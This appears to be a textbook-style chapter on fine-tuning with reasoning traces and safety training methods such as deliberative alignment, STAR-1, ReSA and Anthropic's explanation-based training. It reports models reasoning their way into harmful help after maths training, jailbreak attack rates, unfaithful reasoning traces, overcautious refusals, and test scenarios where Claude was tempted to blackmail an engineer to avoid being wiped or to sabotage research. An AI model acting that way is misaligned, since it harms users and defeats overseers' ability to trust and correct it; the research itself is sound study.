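Stronger models gained more from the same mathematics traces. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 12.0% to 47.7% and the 4-billion-parameter model from 11.0% to 30.7%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 5.7% to 5.0%. The smallest model's AIME responses averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the token limit. On one number theory problem, it wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times. It had picked up the phrases used in checking but couldn't use them to finish the problem. Training still helped it on MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

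Size alone doesn't explain the difference. InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters but started out much weaker at mathematics than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5's AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

### Better reasoning, worse safety

The same mathematics training made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. They also searched the traces for phrases that justify helping, such as "for educational purposes".

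| Qwen3-14B-Base | Fully harmful responses | Responses with several self-justifying phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics without traces | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics with traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model often gave a brief refusal. After training with traces, it tended to begin with a warning, reason its way to an acceptable purpose for the request, and then provide the harmful details. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

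The comparison is strong evidence that the traces were responsible, since both datasets had the same problems and final solutions. General helpfulness is an unlikely explanation, because the model trained without traces scored higher on a test of open-ended replies. The evidence for the self-justification account is weaker. A long trace has more room for the phrases the researchers counted, so some of the increase may be due to length. The experiment also used base models, which had no dedicated safety training, and records with no safety examples, so it doesn't show how much safety a well-trained assistant would lose.

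### New reasoning or existing ability?

The Countdown result supports two views of SFT. The student applied what it learned from the game to other problems, so it did more than memorise. But the game can't teach geometry or number theory, so the student must already have had the knowledge it needed.

Yu and colleagues describe this dispute in their October 2026 survey. One side holds that SFT mainly changes how a model behaves. Its evidence includes the experiment in which training on ten records, even damaged ones, greatly improved mathematics scores. It also includes studies in which models trained on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while RL-trained models did. The second finding is weaker evidence, because the shortest solutions contain no backtracking to imitate.

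The other side cites tests that give a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability a, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

`1 − (1 − a)^k`

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If SFT still raises the score when k, the number of attempts, is large, it has probably done more than increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. Yu and colleagues cite studies that found such gains, and another in which models combined simple skills from their training to solve harder problems.

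The Countdown experiment is probably the strongest evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing ability, because its records contained so little of the mathematics that improved. The earlier experiment with artificial word problems is the strongest evidence for new learning. Its small models were trained from scratch and so had no existing ability, yet they solved many problems longer than any in their training. Although this was not fine-tuning, it shows that imitation can teach a method that extends beyond the examples.

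SFT can also add facts to a pretrained model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions and answers about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The model's accuracy rose from 0% to 80%, and it also correctly answered 80% of questions that used the facts indirectly. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much each process contributes. With a strong base model and few records, most of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had.

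### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, as logit distillation does, but on responses that the student has just written instead of stored text. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss for one response is:

`L = Σ_t Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]`

The sums run over positions t and possible tokens v. At each position, the update changes a token's score in proportion to q(v) − p(v). Suppose the student has just written "12 − 5 = 8" and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 as the next token, while the teacher gives it 0.8. The update then raises the score of "Wait" in proportion to the difference, 0.7. Training on a stored record with a perfect trace could not teach this correction, because the trace would not contain the mistake.

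Shenfeld and colleagues derived their self-distillation method from a version of the loss with p and q swapped, but found that the version above worked better. Their teacher is a copy of the student with an example answer in its prompt. Self-distillation scored 89% on the disaster questions and 98% on the indirect ones, compared with 80% for SFT on both. A model taught three skills in turn by self-distillation kept the earlier skills, while SFT largely overwrote them.

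The method depends on how well the copy can use the example. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored seven points higher on science questions with a 14-billion-parameter model. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", even though the student's prompt contains no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens largely prevents this.

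### Rollout-adaptive SFT

Another approach keeps the written solutions but relies on them less when the student can already solve the problem. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, have the student attempt selected problems K times and measure the share of correct attempts, ζ. The written solution then gets this weight:

`W = W_min + (1 − ζ)(W_max − W_min)`

Each correct attempt gets a fixed weight, and the method scales the weights for each problem so that they add up to 1. In a made-up example where W_min is 0.5, W_max is 2 and each correct attempt has a weight of 1, the written solution gets all the weight if all four attempts fail, 38% if two succeed and 11% if all four succeed. Wrong attempts affect ζ, but the student doesn't train on them.

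The update for each token is:

`change in weights ∝ W̄ × clip(r) × p × ∇ log p`

W̄ is the response's scaled weight and p is the student's probability for the token. The ratio r is the original model's probability for the response divided by the current student's, averaged per token. It shrinks as the student gives the response more probability, and clipping keeps it within set limits. In ordinary SFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets almost the strongest possible update, but multiplying by p cuts that to a hundredth. This helps preserve the student's existing behaviour, but it may also slow the learning of unfamiliar steps.

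On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5% after SFT, 24.2% with the factor p alone and 27.7% with the full method. Adding the other parts to SFT without p gave only 14.4%, so most of the improvement came from reducing the influence of unlikely tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the full method scored only 0.3 points higher than p alone. The records came from the NuminaMath project, whose human solutions worked badly in Ren and colleagues' experiment, and responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. The results may therefore be weak evidence about SFT on good long traces.

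### Why SFT still comes before RL

RL needs responses that a program can score. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to their base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, disorganised responses from which the software couldn't extract an answer. A short period of SFT fixed the format. R1-Zero shows that RL can work without this stage when the base model is stronger.

SFT can also leave a model that RL can't improve. Chu and colleagues tried RL on a checkpoint that had received too much SFT on one card rule, and the model kept applying that rule when the prompt gave a different one. Habits such as cheating can also carry over from SFT into RL.

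A model that scores well after SFT isn't necessarily a good starting point for RL. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first scores higher, but only the second can learn from GRPO, because its attempts at the same problem have mixed results.

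Yu and colleagues cite studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL, which seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' advice to train for longer. The goals differ, because RL needs a model that makes varied attempts, while a model that will get no RL needs the best score SFT can give it. The evidence on whether to use SFT before RL is also mixed. In models that work with images, SFT helped later RL mainly when the base model was weak, and sometimes harmed it when the base model was strong. But some methods appeared to beat SFT followed by RL only because of software bugs, and SFT followed by RL did best after researchers fixed them. For choosing a checkpoint for RL, Yu and colleagues cite work that recommends using the loss on held-out records or the success rate over many attempts, rather than accuracy on a single attempt.

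## Teaching written safety rules through reasoning traces

A program can check an arithmetic answer, such as a baker having 7 rolls left, but not whether a model should help with a suspicious request. Developers need another standard for judging records about such requests, and it can be a written specification. Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, December 2024) uses reasoning traces to teach a model the specification itself. The trained model should recall the relevant rules and reason about them without having them in its prompt.

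### One record, from rules to training

OpenAI attributes the failures of earlier safety training to models having to respond immediately and having to work out the rules from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems in the following stages, illustrated with an invented record and rules.

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
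2. They collect prompts and sort them by safety category. One prompt reads: "My flatmate leaves her laptop unlocked. How can I read her messages without her finding out?" It goes into the privacy category.
3. Software places the privacy rules in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. The rules forbid helping anyone read another person's private messages unless that person agrees. They allow advice on protecting one's own messages.
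4. The model writes several responses. In the first, the trace reads: "The user wants to read someone else's messages in secret. The privacy rules forbid helping with that unless she agrees, and leaving a laptop unlocked isn't agreeing. I should refuse, but I can offer help with the underlying problem." The output declines and offers help with raising the problem with the flatmate. A second response refuses without mentioning a rule. A third treats the unlocked laptop as permission and gives instructions.
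5. A reward model that can see the rules scores the responses. The first scores well, and software discards the other two.
6. Software deletes the rules from the prompt. The record now contains only the user's question, the trace and the output.
7. The developers fine-tune the model on this record and many others like it.
8. RL follows, on prompts without the rules. One of them might be "How can I stop my flatmate reading my messages?" The reward model still sees the rules, so it gives a low score to a model that refuses this harmless request.

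People write the rules, but nobody has to write a trace or an output by hand.

### How a trace can teach a rule

Stages 3 to 7 are context distillation, with the rules as the extra text. If s stands for the rules, the model samples a trace c and output o from p(c, o | x, s). SFT then raises the student's probability of the same text given the prompt x alone. Leaving the filter aside, the average loss per response is:

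`H + KL( p(c, o | x, s) ‖ p_student(c, o | x) )`

H measures the variety of the sampled responses, which the student can't change. The KL divergence reaches zero when the student, without the rules, responds exactly as the original model did with them.

The same formula would apply to records without traces, but those would teach much less about the rules. The reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits requests about private messages, fraud and weapons equally well, so a student can learn to predict it by recognising forbidden requests in general.

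To predict the trace above, the student also has to learn that the other person's agreement matters. Suppose it gives "unless" a probability of only 0.05 after "forbid helping with that", which is a loss of 3.0. If training on many privacy records raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22, and the student has learned that a privacy rule is likely to contain this exception.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can only teach the parts of the specification that appear in the traces. If no trace discusses an exception, the exception never enters the loss. Traces that cite "rule 3" without restating it might teach the student the rule's number but little of its content.

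Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, also begins with written principles. A model uses them to judge or revise responses, but OpenAI points out that training uses only the resulting labels. In the flatmate example, the model would learn that refusing is better than giving instructions. It would need many comparisons to infer that the right response depends on permission. A model trained on the traces can write out the rule and apply it to a new case.

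Both methods use a model's judgment to train a model. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this can work, though it sounds circular, because a model that understands a rule can help train itself to follow it. He compares this to the occultist Aleister Crowley, who tried to stop using the word "I" by cutting himself whenever he said it. Crowley could already tell when he had broken the rule and only needed to change his behaviour. The argument depends on the model reading the rule correctly, since a misreading would affect both the traces and their scores.

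### OpenAI's results

OpenAI compared o1, its first model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included StrongREJECT, which used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and XSTest, which used harmless requests that look suspicious. OpenAI reported that o1 was better at avoiding harmful outputs and more willing to answer harmless requests, whereas safety training often improves one at the expense of the other.

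These results are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use deliberative alignment as a baseline, including in tests of agents. Even at the time, Alexander noted that o1 scored only about 95% on one of the benchmarks. In *On Deliberative Alignment* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz added that people had designed the jailbreaks for models that didn't reason about rules, so attackers might find new ones aimed at the reasoning.

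The comparison also can't show how much the records contributed. The other models differed from o1 in much more than their safety training, and o1 was trained with RL as well as SFT. Experiments with open models are more informative because they change fewer things at once.

### SafeChain and STAR-1

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models and found that none was reliably safe on both StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. They then built a safety dataset of 40,000 records with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning two models on it made them safer and preserved their performance on six mathematics and coding tests.

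In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) followed OpenAI's recipe more closely, but used only SFT. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with the rules for its category in the prompt. GPT-4o then scored every response from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 records to keep the sources and categories balanced.

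The table compares datasets on two Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Safety is the average share of safe responses on four sets of harmful requests, and reasoning is the average score on five tests.

| Training data | 1.5B model: safety | 1.5B model: reasoning | 7B model: safety | 7B model: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random records | 66.1% | 41.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
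| SafeChain, 40,000 records | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1 candidates with lower scores, 1,000 records | 76.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 records | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Using 40 times as many SafeChain records raised the safety score by only 3.5 to 5.2 points, while choosing records that GPT-4o scored higher raised it by 9.4 to 14.3 points. Three larger models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, also reached a safety score of about 95% when trained on STAR-1. Across all five models, the average reasoning score fell by about a point, though it rose for the largest model.

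Wang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage over SafeChain to traces that apply explicit rules. That is plausible, but the two datasets also contain different requests. Every STAR-1 prompt is harmful, and the four safety tests reward refusals without penalising unnecessary ones, so a model could score higher just by refusing more often.

On XSTest, two models trained on STAR-1 avoided unnecessary refusals only 68.9% of the time. To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Adding these records raised the figure to 78.1% but lowered safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

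### Do the traces make the difference?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on STAR-1 with the traces removed. The table gives average safety scores for reasoning models and for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

| Starting model | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
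| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The traces clearly helped the reasoning models, especially the smallest, but the instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning an unfamiliar style of reasoning disrupted these models' existing safety training.

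Alternatively, the models trained on bare refusals may have refused almost everything. The four tests can't distinguish this from good judgment. They also wouldn't show the drop in unnecessary refusals that Nguyen and colleagues found when they added reasoning to SFT.

### AIDSAFE: several models discuss the rules

STAR-1 depends on a strong reasoning model to write the traces. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to produce traces without one. Their method, AIDSAFE, uses several copies of Mixtral 8x22B, an ordinary language model, for each request. One copy lists the user's possible intentions, innocent and harmful, and another drafts a trace and a response. Other copies take turns correcting or adding to the draft under five written policies, until they agree or reach a limit. A final copy removes thoughts that are repetitive, deceptive or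 inconsistent with the policies.

Claude 3 Sonnet scored the traces from 1 to 5. The discussion in AIDSAFE mainly made the traces follow the policies more closely. They scored 4.27 for adherence, compared with 3.85 for traces that Mixtral wrote in a single attempt. Scores for relevance, coherence and completeness were already above 4.6 and hardly changed.

Kumarage and colleagues combined 5,000 safety records with 5,000 general ones and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 90% of them. They report that the models became much more resistant to jailbreaks, with slightly lower general ability and slightly more unnecessary refusals. One of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had no previous safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve.

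### ReSA: draft an answer, then check it

A harmful request can be hard to recognise when someone disguises it as, for example, a scene in a novel. The answer is often easier to judge because it contains the harmful instructions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, built their ReSA dataset around this idea. Each trace first summarises the answer the user wants, then checks the summary against safety policies. The output either answers the question or refuses.

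In a ReSA version of the flatmate record, the trace would begin with a short plan for opening the messages and hiding the intrusion, followed by a note that the plan invades someone's privacy. The output would be a refusal. Most models refuse to write such plans, so Cao and colleagues used a model without safety training to write them for the harmful requests.

The full dataset has 80,426 records. More than half are about harmless requests, including 29,072 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of different sizes to find out how many records are necessary.

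| Records | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 93% | 78% |
| 100 | 88% | 87% | 72% |
| 500 | 89% | 91% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 90% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 95% | 76% |
| 80,426 | 94% | 94% | 76% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that 500 records can perform comparably to the full dataset. That is roughly true of safety, although unsafe responses fall from 11% with 500 records to 6% with all of them. The model also refused more harmless requests than before training when trained on 500 or 1,000 records, but fewer when trained on 5,000. A few hundred examples seem enough to teach the format and general caution, but it takes more to teach the model when caution is unnecessary.

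The small samples had 15 passes and the full dataset only two, so the results don't isolate the number of records.

Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment. It responded safely to 90.0% of prompts in two kinds of attack, compared with 93.3% for ReSA, and the two methods scored within a point of each other on harmless requests. Drafting an answer first therefore had a small advantage, and the same team implemented both methods.

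### What the student keeps from its teacher and its earlier training

In OpenAI's method, the teacher is an earlier version of the student, but most open versions use a different, stronger teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) combined seven reasoning models as teachers with six ordinary models as students, using the roughly 41,000 prompts collected for STAR-1.

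Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. This resembles the finding in mathematics that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Training on traces from weak teachers damaged general ability more predictably. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about half as high as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A developer can't assume that training on safety records will affect only safety, because the student learns its teacher's way of reasoning along with the rules.

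The students were also inconsistent in how safely they answered the same request. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had failed in a single attempt, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so the students had learned to deliberate but did not always reach a safe decision.

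Pathmanathan and Huang trace these failures to the student's original model. They fed each response to the student before and after training and compared the token probabilities. The probabilities differed less on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The models' internal activity at the last token showed the same pattern more clearly.

They then used this pattern to choose, from eight responses, the one on which the two versions' internal activity differed most. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, and it still helped after RL. But it also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" the paper describes.

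The selection results show that the difference is useful for spotting unsafe responses, but they are weaker evidence about where unsafe behaviour comes from. Training taught the model to write refusals that discuss safety rules, so those refusals would produce larger differences. An unsafe response may look more like the original model's output simply because it is an ordinary helpful answer.

### Cases instead of detailed rules

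A detailed specification can make a model too literal. Suppose an instructor asks for code to attack a practice website that students will use in a closed laboratory. A model that literally applies a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse, even though the request may be reasonable. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compare such rules to statutes and propose adding the equivalent of legal precedents.

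The prompt for the flatmate record might contain a short instruction to respect social norms and the law, followed by two example cases. The right response is to refuse a user who wants to read a friend's phone in secret, and to help a user who wants to lock a phone against a curious friend. The trace would then compare the new request with these cases.

Jin and colleagues first put the rules or cases in the prompt without any training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, detailed rules raised the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request, from 44.4% to 78.3%. On Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, they lowered PAIR's success rate from 84.0% to 55.8%. Cases worked somewhat better than detailed rules for both models.

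In context distillation, the training traces come from a model that has the rules in its prompt. If the rules cause that model to reason poorly, SFT may train the student to reason the same way. OpenAI began with a strong reasoning model, which probably reduced this risk.

Next, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 500 harmful requests paired with different kinds of response. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded afterwards. PAP attacks hide the purpose of a request behind a misleading justification. CADA, in the last row, uses the cases with RL instead of SFT.

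| Training | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| SFT on bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| SFT on reasoning from cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| CADA | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Reasoning from cases beat reasoning from detailed rules in every column, but by only 1.3 points for Deepthought under PAIR. Bare refusals protected Deepthought best but led to many more refusals of harmless requests. SFT on cases also made both models refuse slightly more harmless requests, while CADA made them refuse slightly fewer than before training.

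For small open models, the results favour cases over detailed rules. They don't show that detailed rules are worse for a model that can apply them well, and they cover only one way of writing the rules. Developers also don't have to choose between rules and cases, since a specification can include both.

### Does the model decide by its reasoning?

A model might learn to write approved reasoning without using it to make the decision. Alexander illustrates this with a history teacher who made students write a graded "reflection" on how they had done their homework. They all wrote that they had studied the set material and looked for original sources, but they had actually used Wikipedia. A more capable model might similarly treat its trace as another output to get right.

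Alexander also replies on OpenAI's behalf that it selects traces only for SFT and doesn't grade them during RL, so the model has no continuing incentive to make its reasoning look good. He adds that current models think less well without a trace, so the text must contribute something to their thinking.

The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The filter before SFT favors traces that discuss the rules well, and SFT then trains the student to write such traces. Filtered SFT can act much like RL, so it also puts some pressure on the traces, although one round applies much less than a long run of RL. RL that scores only the output also reinforces the traces that led to good outputs.

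Some open methods give up this protection by letting the reasoning trace affect the reward. CADA's reward is −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with any reasoning. The researchers chose this simple reward because they found that correct refusals generally came with sensible reasoning. But rewarding the presence of reasoning is very close to grading the reasoning itself. ReSA's RL stage also scores part of the trace, the summary of the intended answer. This makes the summary safe enough to show to users, but could teach the model to hide what it would otherwise have written.

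A developer could skip filtering the traces. Williawa, a practitioner posting on the forum LessWrong, argues that filtering is mainly for efficiency. In williawa's experiments, unfiltered traces and the model trained on them both mentioned the relevant parts of the specification 80% to 90% of the time. RL could then teach the model to follow the specification without anyone looking at the traces.

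Filtering can do more than save effort, according to williawa's own figures. A model trained on single-turn conversations and tested on longer ones mentioned the relevant rules about 50% of the time without filtering and 90% with it. These informal figures come from a forum comment that gives no details of the models or tests. In STAR-1, training on lower-scoring records produced less safe models, which also suggests that filtering matters. But STAR-1 has no RL stage to correct the problems that unfiltered records leave, so williawa could still be right about the full recipe.

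### Evidence that the traces affect decisions

Jiang and colleagues judged the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions separately. Their counts give the following shares of safe answers.

| Test | After a safe trace | After an unsafe trace |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96% | 39% |
| WildJailbreak | 88% | 18% |

The trace therefore predicts the answer well, especially when the trace is safe. This is consistent with the reasoning determining the answer, but it doesn't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if the answer were fixed early and the model then wrote a trace to match.

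Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether the trace influences the answer by forcing the models to start with an empty trace. The answers became safer than with normal reasoning, so the normal trace must have been making them less safe. Forcing the models to think for longer also made them safer, which the researchers attribute to the models having more chance to notice a problem. These tests show that the amount of reasoning matters, but not whether a particular argument in the trace decides the answer.

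DeepSeek had not trained these models to reason from a safety specification as OpenAI did with o1, so the results may not carry over. Training on approved traces could strengthen the link between reasoning and decision, or it could teach the model to produce suitable reasoning whatever it decides. A better test would be to change the rule quoted halfway through a trace and check whether the decision changes. For example, if the flatmate trace were edited to say that an unlocked laptop counts as permission, a model that bases its decision on its trace should help.

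Most of the known failures look like bad reasoning, with the model following its trace to the wrong answer. For example, a model trained by Nguyen and colleagues called the disguised request safe, and models wrote self-justifying traces after mathematics training. Someone who reads the trace can see these failures, and could also easily catch a model that wrote a careful refusal in its trace and then complied. But none of these tests would reveal a model whose trace gives an acceptable reason for something it does for a different reason.

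Mowshowitz raises a different concern, which would remain even if every trace were honest. Deliberative alignment works well for a model that has basically the right aims but makes mistakes applying written rules. If the model's aims are wrong, thinking harder about the rules may only help it find a way around them. Mowshowitz accepts that the method is useful against jailbreaks, but would be alarmed if a developer relied on it as the main way to align much more capable models. OpenAI's tests measured compliance with a content policy, so they offer little evidence on this point.

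## Showing right actions and explaining the reasons

A safety record can show only a model refusing to help someone read a flatmate's messages, or it can also explain that the flatmate hasn't agreed and that reading her messages in secret would betray her trust. The claim that records with explanations generalise better now shapes a good deal of safety training. If it is right, a model trained on many such records should behave well in more situations that the records don't cover.

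*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, argues that good judgment and a few well-understood rules tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about avoiding blame than about the people it talks to, and carry that attitude into other conversations.

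### One dataset, two lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a toy experiment to show what an explanation could add. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American ones.

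Between pretraining and fine-tuning, each copy had gone through midtraining, which uses ordinary documents instead of conversations. The documents explained the preferences, giving affordability as the reason for one copy and American values for the other. After identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

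A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Let A and B be two values that might lie behind the records. If training worked like ideal reasoning from evidence, the odds of A over B would change like this:

`odds after training = odds before training × Π [ p(record | A) / p(record | B) ]`

Π multiplies the ratios for all the records. Each cheese preference is equally likely under either value, so its ratio is 1, and even a million such records wouldn't change the odds. SFT doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula shows two places where a reason can make a difference. Midtraining changes the odds before fine-tuning, and writing the reason into a record changes that record's ratio. For example, if a remark about price has a probability of 0.2 under affordability and 0.01 under American values, one record with that remark multiplies the odds by 20.

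The idea is older than chat assistants. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes RL agents that learned to pick the odd object out of a group. In training, that object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. In later tests, where a different object was the odd one out for each feature, agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations about one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same pattern in agents that learned without acting for themselves, a setup closer to SFT.

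The cheese result itself is fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese records or simply shifted its opinions directly, so they calculated:

`effect = T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)`

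T measures how strongly the model expresses the value. If the documents raise T by 0.2 with or without the cheese records, the effect is 0. Of the 12 comparisons across six models and two values, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. The largest effects were 0.16 for American values, in Llama, and 0.20 for affordability, in Mistral-Nemo, but neither model showed an effect for the other value. One dataset can support two generalisations, and explanatory documents don't reliably determine which one a model learns.

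### Right actions with and without ethical reasoning

The best-known evidence about the records themselves comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional scenario that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email, learns that an employee is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair.

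The researchers first trained the model on scenarios very similar to these. They generated responses and had a judging model keep only those that avoided the unethical option, which left about 10,000 transcripts. Although every transcript showed the right action, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Selecting responses with Anthropic's preference model, which normally scores responses for RL, did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model was poor at judging proper behaviour in such scenarios, as Claude was at the time. If so, a selector can fail on the cases that developers most want to correct, because it has the same weaknesses as the model being trained.

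They then used context distillation. The best set of extra instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only the responses that avoided the unethical option. After training on these, misaligned behaviour fell to about 3%.

Two of the published responses show the difference. In both, the model refuses to tamper with a rival system or its records. Without the extra instructions, it mostly weighs its assigned goals, the safety of fishing boats and the time they spend in repair, and rejects sabotage in one sentence. With the instructions, it lists its duties, points out that altering performance data would be falsification, and plans to challenge the unfair comparison through proper channels.

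| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right actions only, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice, without improving the prompts | 2% |
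| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

All of these datasets had extended thinking turned off, so the records contain no separate reasoning trace. "Reasoning" here means an explanation in the output that a user can read. When an agent explains a decision before acting on it, the explanation may help the model much as a trace would. Still, these results apply to SFT on reasoning traces only by analogy.

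### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble the test can stop a model from misbehaving in the test without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter summary of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

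Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In each case, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
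3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response with extra instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one record, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Attackers are now exploiting the delay this causes. The output leaves the new limit for several teams to decide together, explains why, and suggests allowing automatic actions that are easy to reverse. It also raises the possibility that faster approval would solve the problem without giving the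 software more authority.

Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the much larger sets of similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call this a 28-fold gain in efficiency, which implies a comparison with the 85-million-token dataset. The model trained on advice also had the best score for overall misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. This is better evidence of generalisation than the results on the three scenarios.

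Without the final rewrite, misaligned behaviour was 19%, only slightly below the untrained model's 22%, even though a model with the constitution-based instructions still generated the responses. Skipping the review of the prompts made no reliable difference.

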